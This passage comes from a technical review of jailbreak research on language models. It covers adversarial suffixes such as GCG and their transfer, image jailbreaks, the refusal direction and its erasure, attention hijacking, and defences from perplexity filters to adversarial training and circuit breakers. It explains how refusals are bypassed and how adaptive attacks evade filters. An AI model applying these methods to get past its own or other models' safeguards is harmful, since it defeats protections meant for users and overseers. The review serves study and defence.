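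Model family alone can't explain transfer, since Meade and colleagues found none between two sizes of Llama 2. The strength of the suffix and the weakness of the target also matter. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied both in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four open models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes per model, and tested the suffixes on requests they had not been made for.

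Ball and colleagues use the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. The further a prompt's activations lie along this direction, the more likely the model generally is to refuse. For each combination of suffix and request, they measured how far the suffix shifted the activations in the opposite direction. The size of this shift was the strongest predictor of success on three of the four models. On the fourth, Vicuna-13B, the best predictor was how far the request's activations lay along the refusal direction without the suffix.

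An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by between 21 and 37 on the other models, with the other factors at their average. If a suffix had a 9% chance of working, multiplying its odds by 3 would raise the chance to about 23%, and multiplying them by 21 would raise it to about 68%. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the one the suffix was made for had little effect.

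Part of this result is nearly circular, since a suffix that stops a model from refusing should also move its activations away from the refusal direction. An attacker also can't measure this push on a private model. But Ball and colleagues tested whether it could guide the search by adding a term to GCG's loss that rewarded a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the average success rate rose only from 1.4% to 2.1%.

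Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which was hard to jailbreak, worked better on the more vulnerable Qwen-2.5-3B than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. This fits the findings of Meade and colleagues, whose suffixes transferred mainly to models with weaker safety training. It also suggests that a high success rate on an easy source model is weak evidence that a suffix will work on a harder one.

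The same idea may explain why a long search can reduce transfer. GCG's loss measures only how probable the opening of the reply is on the source models. Lowering that loss further need not make the suffix better at suppressing refusal, which is the effect likely to carry over to other models.

### Images transfer between classifiers but rarely between chat models

Adversarial images made for one image classifier often fooled others, and Carlini and colleagues had broken every chat model they attacked through images. An attacker might therefore expect an image optimised on one vision-language model (a chat model that accepts images) to break others.

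Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested transfer on more than 40 open models. An optimised image always broke the model it was made for, usually within 500 gradient steps, and worked on many different requests. But it had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same image network or language model. An image optimised on eight models at once broke all eight but none outside the group.

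They then looked for the point at which transfer begins by testing nearly identical models, and found that it faded even between earlier and later versions of one model. They optimised an image on a model trained for one full pass through its training data, where it scored about 87.5% on a measure of harmful and helpful replies. On versions that started from the same weights but were trained on some additional data, the image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. When they trained the original model for two more passes, the image scored about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.

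Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images give an attacker too much freedom. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are around 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, while the number of possible images of the size they used has about two million digits, so a search can easily find an image that exploits something specific to the one model, or the eight models, under attack. This would explain why breaking eight models took no longer than breaking one.

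The number of options open to the attacker can't be the only reason, though. The attacks on small CIFAR-10 images could shift each of 3,072 numbers by up to 8 levels in either direction, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered images, far more than the number of possible suffixes. Yet those attacks transferred well between networks of the same kind.

The attacker's goal probably explains part of the difference. In those tests on image classifiers, any wrong label counted as a success, while a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of answer. The classifiers had also learned the same task from the same pictures. Ball and colleagues list several explanations that image researchers have proposed for transfer, including similar gradients and different models learning the same fragile features. All of these explanations depend on the models having something in common.

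Vision-language models may have less in common than they appear to. A small connecting network turns the output of the image network into vectors that the language model can use, and Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this connection matters most for transfer. In one test, they started two models from the same image network, language model and connector. They trained the first model's connector alone, then its connector and language model together. They trained both parts of the second model together from the start. No adversarial image transferred from the second model to the first. Two language models, by contrast, take the same words as input and are trained on broadly similar text, so a text suffix is more likely to affect both.

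Transfer became reliable only when the attackers had many near-copies of the target. Images optimised on eight highly similar models worked almost as well on a ninth, except when that ninth model had the two-stage training. An outsider would not normally have near-copies of a private model. Distillation could make an open model more similar to the private one, but in Angell and colleagues' experiments, the similarity stopped rising well before training ended.

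## What an adversarial suffix changes inside the model

Some research tries to explain refusals and jailbreaks through a model's activations. This work identified a refusal direction in the activations, and Ball and colleagues found that the best predictor of transfer was how far a suffix pushes activations away from that direction. A working suffix changes thousands of activations, however, and most of the changes may have nothing to do with its success. The most informative studies therefore also alter some activations directly and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

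### A direction that controls refusal

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer of the network reads this list and adds to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that chat models largely control refusal through one direction in these numbers, meaning one fixed pattern of increases and decreases. They found the direction as follows:

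1. Give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the residual stream at one layer and one token near the end of each prompt.
2. Average the recorded numbers over the harmful requests, and separately over the harmless ones.
3. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a candidate direction.
4. Do the same for other layers and tokens, and keep a candidate that strongly affects refusal.

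Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 4) for harmful requests and (2, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and scaling it to a length of one gives (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with activations of (6, 3) then has a value of 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6 along the refusal direction. To erase the direction, the researchers subtract 6 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (2.4, −1.8). Its value along the direction is zero, and everything at right angles to the direction is unchanged. In general, for activations x and a refusal direction r of length one:

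$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$$

Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion weights, while the models wrote their replies. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When the direction was added instead, models refused even to list the benefits of yoga. The direction therefore can't be just a by-product of refusing.

Arditi and colleagues had much less evidence on suffixes. They tested one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B, and saw the value along the refusal direction drop towards the level of harmless requests. In the toy case, a suffix might move the activations from (6, 3) to (3, 1), which lowers the value from 6 to 2.6. They did not restore the direction to see whether the refusal came back, so the result does not show that the drop caused the model to stop refusing.

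Ball and colleagues later found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They also measured how far a suffix moves the activations at right angles to the refusal direction. In the toy case, this distance is 1.2, compared with 3.4 along the refusal direction. Movement at right angles also helped predict success, but it mattered less than movement along the refusal direction, and its role differed between models.

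### Evidence for more than one direction

The "refusal direction" may be misnamed, because harmful requests differ from harmless ones in being harmful as well as in being refused. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Activations at the last token of the user's message grouped requests mainly by whether they were harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful one, while activations at the last of the markers that follow the message grouped them mainly by whether the model refused.

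The team then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second, and added each to the activations for harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to which the correct answer was no. Adding the harmfulness direction led the models to answer yes, while adding the refusal direction left the answer at no. The two directions have different effects, and a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreak methods weakened the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal.

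In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked at reasons for refusing other than harm. They computed separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, requests that lack necessary details, and tasks a model can't do. Two directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet adding any of them to the activations had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

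Erasing the safety direction, by contrast, sharply reduced refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Refusal in general therefore has several components, but a single direction accounted for most of the safety refusals, which are the ones relevant to jailbreaks.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) challenges the single-direction account. It reports several additional directions in Gemma 2 2B that control refusal, and erasing one barely affects how the model represents the others. Each new direction gave a lower attack success rate than those before it, though still well above that of a random direction. Arditi and colleagues' method takes the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of prompts, so it returns one direction even if several exist.

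Suffixes seem to change more than refusal. *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes a test that compared several models' activations at the final marker with and without suffixes generated by Faster-GCG. The suffixes consistently shifted activations towards concepts such as generating harmful content, disclosing secrets and gaming a preference model. The test did not intervene on these concepts, so some of the shifts could be side effects.

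### Safety training that covers the first few words

GCG targets only the opening of a reply. This makes more sense if refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases.

Forcing the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no refusal training, to begin every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% on Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% on Gemma. Ordinary text that begins with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions, so training can make a model look safe by changing only its opening words.

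To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model at every position in a harmful answer. They used the KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose a chat model's first token has a probability of 0.98 of starting a refusal and 0.02 of starting an answer, while its base model's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is about 2.16. If the chat model's probabilities at a later token are 0.7 and 0.3 and the base model's are 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is only about 0.02. In the real models, the divergence was also much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

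Qi and colleagues trace this to how developers train models. People who write example replies don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the later part of a harmful answer, so training can't penalise it.

When researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%. This helps explain why an attack that controls only the start of a reply often makes the model complete the harmful answer.

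As a remedy, the team proposed training the model on harmful answers that break off into a refusal. They made 256 such examples, each with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, and mixed them with harmless requests paired with the model's original replies. They then further fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the mixture.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
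| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same collection of 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model remained nearly as useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Training that reached deeper into the reply made the model harder to attack, which supports the diagnosis.

GCG still succeeded on 18.4% of the requests, while supplying 40 tokens of the answer directly worked on only 4.5%. If a suffix only produced an agreeable opening, its success rate should have fallen about as far. The difference suggests that a suffix also affects how the model continues after the opening.

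### How a suffix dominates the end of the prompt

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif found more direct evidence of this in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They combined their 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 attack prompts. The strongest suffixes worked on 20% to 60% of the requests.

In a language model, information passes between tokens only through attention, the part of each layer in which a token collects a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens. To test which routes from the suffix mattered, the team took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. When they blocked the markers between the user's message and the reply, almost every attack failed. Blocking the other groups made attacks fail only occasionally.

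To test whether the markers only pass on the instruction to begin by agreeing, the team supplied the agreeable opening themselves and blocked the same route again. For most suffixes, this still made more than 60% of the attacks fail. They also ran the test in reverse on 300 pairs of attacks on the same request, one failed and one successful. When they copied what attention had delivered to the markers in the successful attack into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

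The researchers then measured how much of the information that the last marker collects comes from the suffix. If y is the total attention output at that marker and $y_s$ is the suffix's contribution, the suffix's dominance is:

$$D_s = \frac{y_s \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

If the suffix contributes (4, 2) and the rest of the prompt contributes (−1, 2), the total is (3, 4) and the suffix's dominance is (4 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 25 = 0.8. The rest of the prompt accounts for the other 0.2. The dominance of GCG suffixes was about 1.5 times that of other text in the same position, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the request's contribution almost vanished in the later layers.

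Across 350 suffixes, those that worked on more requests tended to have higher dominance. The correlation was moderate, peaking at 0.55 in one layer. It also held among only the attacks the model refused, so dominance does not merely reflect that an attack has already worked.

To test whether dominance causes success, Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the attention contributions from the user's message to the markers by attention weight, and cut the top 1% to a tenth of their size. On sets of 1,500 attack prompts, GCG's success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, to 16% on Qwen2.5 and to 24% on Llama 3.1. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by at most one percentage point. To encourage dominance instead, the team changed GCG's loss to also reward attention to the suffix. The average suffix for Gemma2 then worked on 20.9% of requests, up from 11.2%.

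These results are strong tests of the mechanism but weaker evidence that suppression works as a defence, because nobody optimised the suffixes against the altered models. They also fit the refusal-direction account. Arditi and colleagues measured that direction near the end of the prompt, and if little information from the request reaches the markers there, little is present to trigger a refusal.

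The account may not cover every kind of optimised string. When Eddoubi and colleagues placed the optimised tokens before the request, attention at most layers of a Llama model stayed mainly on the request, even in successful attacks. Only the earlier layers paid more attention to the optimised tokens. The two results don't directly conflict, because Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the tokens of the target opening, while Ben-Tov and colleagues measured what reached the markers. Blocking the markers' attention to a string placed before the request would show whether it works the same way.

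### Optimising against the refusal direction

If a suffix works by suppressing the refusal direction, an attacker could optimise for that instead of for a particular opening to the reply. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, July 2026) introduced activation-guided GCG, which replaces GCG's loss with the squared value of the activations along the refusal direction. One version minimised this value at a single layer and token, and another across all layers and tokens. With each version, they optimised one shared suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat over 200 steps, and they scored the replies in three ways.

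| Method | Reply contains no refusal phrase | Llama Guard judges it unsafe | HarmBench judges it harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Activation-guided, one layer and token | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Activation-guided, all layers and tokens | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Refusal direction erased, no suffix | 98% | 54% | 62% |

By the two judge models' scores, activation-guided suffixes almost never produced a harmful answer, although they did slightly better than ordinary GCG. The first measure makes the attack look very strong, but it also counts 39% of the replies to plain requests as successes, and neither judge rated any of those replies harmful.

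Cakar and colleagues interpret the 91% as a sign that the model may represent refusal across many layers and tokens. The judges' scores don't settle this, since the version that covers every layer and token scored higher with Llama Guard and lower with HarmBench. Erasing the direction (last row) led to harmful answers more than half of the time, so the suffixes probably had a much smaller effect on the model's internal state. Together with the small gain from Ball and colleagues' modified loss, this suggests that a short string of real tokens is a much weaker way to change the activations than editing them directly.

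Cakar and colleagues conclude that larger models resist both activation-based and suffix-based attacks, but they ran the activation-guided attack only on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their results for larger models come from Soft-GCG, a continuous relaxation of GCG that optimises for an agreeable opening. Measured by refusal phrases, it succeeded 58% of the time on Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights, 34% on the one with 4 billion and 0% on the one with 12 billion. It scored 100% on the smallest model (270 million weights), but that model's output had become incoherent.

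The researchers suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way, but they didn't measure this in the Gemma test. The larger models may have had better safety training, and the team ran the attack with limited computation. Gemma 3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens also makes the search harder, but all models in the family share it, so it can't explain the differences between them. The attack had a 0% success rate on the 12-billion-weight model, but a stronger attack might succeed.

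### Is refusal training a thin layer?

Many researchers conclude from such results that refusal training is a thin layer over abilities it leaves intact. The claim that the abilities remain is better supported than the claim that the layer is thin. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six small updates to the weights. A model could hardly learn to answer a wide range of harmful requests so quickly if training had removed the ability. Erasing the refusal direction requires no examples of harmful answers, and it worked on models with up to 72 billion weights.

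Whether the layer has to be thin is much less certain. The best reply to the claim is that the thinness comes from how developers trained these models, and that other training can reach deeper. Qi and colleagues showed this with only 256 examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) adds evidence from a staged version of a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies about three times as strongly as the standard version over the first 128 positions, averaged over three models. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, the suppression was 2.7 times as strong.

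Such training may also have more to build on than models' replies suggest. In a test described in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the markers that normally open a reply into the middle of one. The activations at these markers distinguished harmful text from harmless text, and did so more clearly in longer replies. The reply's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. So a model can carry information that its reply is harmful while still writing it, and some defences try to use that information.

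Deeper refusal training answers the criticism that refusal training is thin, but not the criticism that it leaves harmful abilities in place. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make Llama-2-7B-Chat harmful after the extra training, though less easily in several cases. Deeper refusal training can therefore make an ability harder to reach without removing it. That may be enough for models with private weights, where users can send only text, if no text gets past the refusals. The suffix experiments that look inside models can't settle this, because almost all of them used models with fewer than 10 billion weights. A larger model could process a suffix differently even if it also has a refusal direction.

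## Trials of defences: filtering prompts and training against attacks

Qi and colleagues made a model harder to attack by extending its refusal training, without training it on optimised suffixes. Image research suggests that developers could also inspect or rewrite each input before the model reads it, or train the model on attacks. Jain and colleagues tried simple versions of both approaches in September 2023, weeks after GCG appeared. Most of their tests used suffixes that GCG had optimised on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B.

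### Perplexity filters

GCG's suffixes mostly look like gibberish, so a language model can recognise them as improbable text. The usual measure is perplexity. Its logarithm is the average negative log-probability of the tokens:

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

Four tokens of ordinary text with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 have an average negative log-probability of 1.15 (using natural logs). Four random tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each have an average of 9.21.

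Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, so the filter blocks only text that is less predictable than all of those requests. They also tried a version that checks the prompt in windows of ten tokens, because a long request can hide a short suffix. If 80 ordinary tokens have an average log perplexity of 2 and a 20-token suffix averages 9, the whole prompt averages only 3.4, but a window inside the suffix averages about 9.

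The windowed filter caught every suffix on all five models tested, and the whole-prompt filter missed only 1% on one of them. But the whole-prompt filter also blocked an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter blocked an average of 9%, or 15% when it used Vicuna's probabilities. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many for a filter working alone, and suggested sending suspicious prompts to a second defence instead of discarding them.

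They also tested an adaptive attack, which added a penalty for high perplexity to GCG's loss. A small penalty got almost every suffix past the whole-prompt filter but only about 20% past the windowed one, and a larger penalty made the suffixes useless. With the small penalty, shortening the suffixes from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate from 32% to 52%, and 32% of the shorter suffixes passed the windowed filter.

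A perplexity filter can't stop attacks that look like ordinary text. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested one against several attacks on Vicuna-13B. The filter cut GCG's success rate from 71% to 9%, but the rate stayed at 49% for AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that produces readable prompts, and at 77% for Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search. The random-search attack probably gets through because its long handwritten prompt lowers the average perplexity of the whole input.

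### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

Paraphrasing is meant to remove the suffix without having to detect it. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword each prompt before it went to the target model, and the reworded version usually kept the request and dropped the gibberish.

Retokenisation keeps the text but splits it into different tokens. Many chat programs build tokens by merging shorter pieces of text. The defence skips some of these merges at random, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". A suffix that relies on particular tokens may then stop working. The table shows success rates when the defence skipped 40% of the merges. A dash marks a combination that the team did not report.

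| Model | Plain request | Request with suffix | With suffix, paraphrased | With suffix, retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | – |
| Falcon-7B | 78% | 70% | – | 78% |

Paraphrasing prompts returned Vicuna and Guanaco almost exactly to their behaviour without an adversarial suffix. It did little for Alpaca, which answered nearly all harmful requests even without one. Retokenisation was a much weaker defence, and it raised Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%, perhaps because Vicuna had learned to refuse only requests split into tokens in the usual way.

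Paraphrasing and retokenisation both made the models less useful. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow ordinary instructions, paraphrasing lowered performance by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% on Guanaco. This may be partly because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it. Retokenisation lowered Vicuna's win rate on the same test from 54.4% to 47.6%, and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

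An attacker who knows the paraphrasing model can try to make it reproduce an adversarial suffix. Jain and colleagues used GCG to find a prompt that made Llama-2-7B-Chat, acting as the paraphraser, output a ten-token adversarial string exactly. This single demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. Their adaptive attack on retokenisation, which used suffixes of single characters separated by spaces, did no better than ordinary suffixes.

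### Does a costly search favour the defender?

Detectors like these have universally failed in image research, according to Zou and colleagues, because an attacker can attack the detector and the classifier together. Adding a second goal to the loss is easy when the attacker can change thousands of pixel values slightly.

Jain and colleagues argued that text may be different from images. It was hard for GCG to find suffixes that both lowered perplexity and broke the model, because it can change only a few tokens and can't make small adjustments to them. GCG also needs far more computation than an image attack, so a defence that multiplies the computation required could be valuable even if it can be broken. A company can make attacks harder still by keeping its filter's weights secret. Jain and colleagues pointed out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID get much of their security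 from secret parameters.

They acknowledged that this advantage might disappear if text optimisers improved, and the readable prompts of Turbal and colleagues and the stronger searches in *Claudini* have already reduced it. The argument also doesn't account for universal suffixes, which let attackers use the result of one search for many requests, and it doesn't apply to jailbreaks that people or other language models write without such a search. The heavy computation that searches require probably does help defenders, but mainly against attackers who have to run a new search for every request.

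### Adversarial training on images

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks that an algorithm generates during the training. Mądry and colleagues described it as a minimum over the model's weights of a maximum over attacks:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, T(x) is the set of permitted changes to a picture x with correct label y, and E is the average over the training data. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for weights that keep the average loss low under the worst change.

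Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of pictures, PGD searches for the worst changes it can find against the current weights. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered pictures correctly. Because the weights have changed, PGD has to search again for the next batch. With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

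RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, tests each one with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the best accuracy under attack rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 71% in 2023, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). The 2023 leader scored 93.27% on unaltered pictures, according to the copy of the ranking in Carlini's *Initial Query*. Its developers used 50 million synthetic pictures, a thousand times the number in CIFAR-10's training set.

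*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a further gain of about 3 points, to about 74%, with more computation. This is probably still the record, because *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in this category of RobustBench, none from after 2024. RobustBench ranks only 30 models on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. It also halves the permitted change to 4/255 there, so the ImageNet scores can't be compared directly with those for CIFAR-10.

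More computation seems unlikely to close the remaining gap. Debenedetti and colleagues found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates that matching human accuracy on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. People in the paper's small test were right only about 90% of the time, because roughly one in ten altered pictures no longer fitted its original label. A perfect score therefore isn't a sensible goal, but the best classifier was still about 16 points below human accuracy.

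Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Mądry and colleagues' network lost about 8 percentage points, and even the 2023 leader, trained on 50 million extra pictures, scored below the 95.2% their network reached with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* notes that robust classifiers and the best ordinary ones often have different architectures, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. A fair test would train the same architecture both ways.

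Zou and colleagues give three reasons why developers almost never use the best image defences in practice: they take too much computation, they substantially reduce ordinary performance, and they usually protect only against a narrowly defined kind of attack. RobustBench's results clearly support the first two. The third follows from the formula, which requires the network to withstand only the changes in T(x). Zou and colleagues asked in 2023 whether adversarial training of language models would have the same problems.

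### R2D2: training on optimised suffixes

For language models, the main obstacle was the computation needed for the inner maximum. Finding a single suffix could take hours, and training needs new attacks continually. Jain and colleagues therefore used harmful prompts written by people. They fine-tuned the chat model Alpaca on a mixture of ordinary instructions and these prompts paired with refusals, but GCG's success rate fell only from 96% to 95%. They also tried directly lowering the probability of the harmful answers, but the model then responded to almost every prompt by repeating the same word or token.

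*HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a standard test set of harmful requests, found a way to train on real GCG suffixes. Its method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them gradually:

1. Pick 8 prompts from the pool and run 5 steps of GCG on each against the current model.
2. Adjust the weights to make the attack's target opening less probable and a fixed refusal more probable.
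3. In the same update, train on ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful.
4. After every 50 updates, replace 20% of the pool with new prompts.

The run took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight GPUs. Each slot in the pool received about 110 GCG steps over the whole run, compared with 500 in a standard attack, so R2D2 only approximately solves the inner maximization problem.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the resulting 7-billion-weight model, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. The improvement was smaller against attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. On MT-Bench, which rates conversational answers out of 10, the defended model scored 6.0, while a comparable chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 6.5.

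Other teams found larger losses in performance. The circuit-breaker team, whose own defence is described below, measured the same MT-Bench score of 6.0 for R2D2 but 7.6 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, about three times the earlier gap. Neither comparison is ideal, because R2D2's developers started from a base model, not Mistral-7B-Instruct.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that the R2D2 model refused the command "Tell me a story" but agreed when the request was phrased as a polite question. It also refused harmful requests phrased as commands but sometimes answered them when they were phrased as polite questions. The model had apparently learned to refuse commands, because nearly all the harmful requests in its training data were commands. Standard knowledge tests had missed this because they usually leave out the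 markers of a chat conversation, and the model refused mainly when those markers were present.

### Attacks on embeddings and activations

Xhonneux and colleagues greatly reduced the computation needed for the inner maximum by attacking the embeddings instead of the tokens. During training, the attack may shift each token's embedding by 5% to 10% of an average embedding's size, in whatever direction makes the harmful answer more probable. Ten gradient steps are enough, and they report that each attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. The whole training takes at least 299 times less computation by their count.

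For a harmful request x, a safe reply y and a harmful reply ŷ, their basic training objective is:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)\big]$$

The first term rewards the model for refusing under attack, and the second rewards it for making the harmful reply less probable. The second term can fall without limit, so training may keep reducing it until the model is useless, which may be what happened to Jain and colleagues' model. Xhonneux and colleagues' first method, CAT, therefore gives almost no reward for improving either term beyond a cut-off, and also trains on ordinary conversations. Their second method, CAPO, compares the probabilities of both replies with those under the original model, which discourages the model from drifting too far from it.

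The permitted shifts are probably too small to reach another real token, so this training was not guaranteed to stop a suffix, but it helped considerably. On the Zephyr chat model, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT, compared with 40% after R2D2. The small model Phi-3-Mini resisted every GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attack after CAPO. Fine-tuning another model, Gemma, without attacks did not make it more robust, so the attacks were essential there.

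In seven versions of Gemma, larger permitted shifts again made the model more robust but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The robustness tests used only 40 requests. An attack with a true success rate of 7% would fail on all 40 in about one in twenty such tests, so Phi-3-Mini could still be somewhat vulnerable despite its perfect score.

*MixAT* (2025) extends the idea by combining embedding attacks with attacks that change the text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT training takes about as long as CAT. It also describes evidence that training on short suffixes can protect against much longer ones, which would make training on real tokens require less computation. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies why resistance to shifted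 embeddings should carry over to real text.

Latent adversarial training attacks a model's internal activations during training. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used PGD to alter the residual stream at four layers, only at the prompt tokens. The attack pushes the model towards a harmful reply, and the training teaches it to refuse anyway. They expected this to work better than changing the input, because activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do.

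They combined this with ordinary refusal training and embedding attacks. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs. In the prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the reply.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
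| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| MMLU (higher is better) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Most of the improvement against GCG came from the extra refusal training, which involved no attacks. This differs from the result on Gemma, perhaps because the models and training objectives were not the same. Training with the latent and embedding attacks helped most against PAIR and prefilling, and it lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points.

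The full method took more than 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 on Llama 2 but about 36 times fewer GPU hours, so counting passes exaggerates the practical savings. Sheshadri and colleagues also found prompts by hand that broke the finished Llama 3 model.

### Circuit breakers: training on harmful output

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should stop defending against attacks one at a time. An attacker can choose from endless inputs, but any harmful answer has to pass through the model's activations. Their method therefore trains the model on harmful text instead of attacks, and changes the activations that the text produces so that the model can't continue writing it.

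The training has two parts. On harmful replies, it penalises any positive cosine similarity between the new model's activations and the original model's, pushing the two towards right angles. For example, if the original activations were (3, 4), the new ones might become (4, −3), which gives a similarity of zero. On ordinary conversations, it penalises the distance between the old and new activations to preserve useful behaviour. Training concentrates on the first part initially, then gradually moves to equal weight on both. If the trained model begins a harmful answer, it should break off, refuse or produce nonsense.

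The team compared its method with ordinary refusal training and R2D2. The average in the table covers ten conditions, including plain requests.

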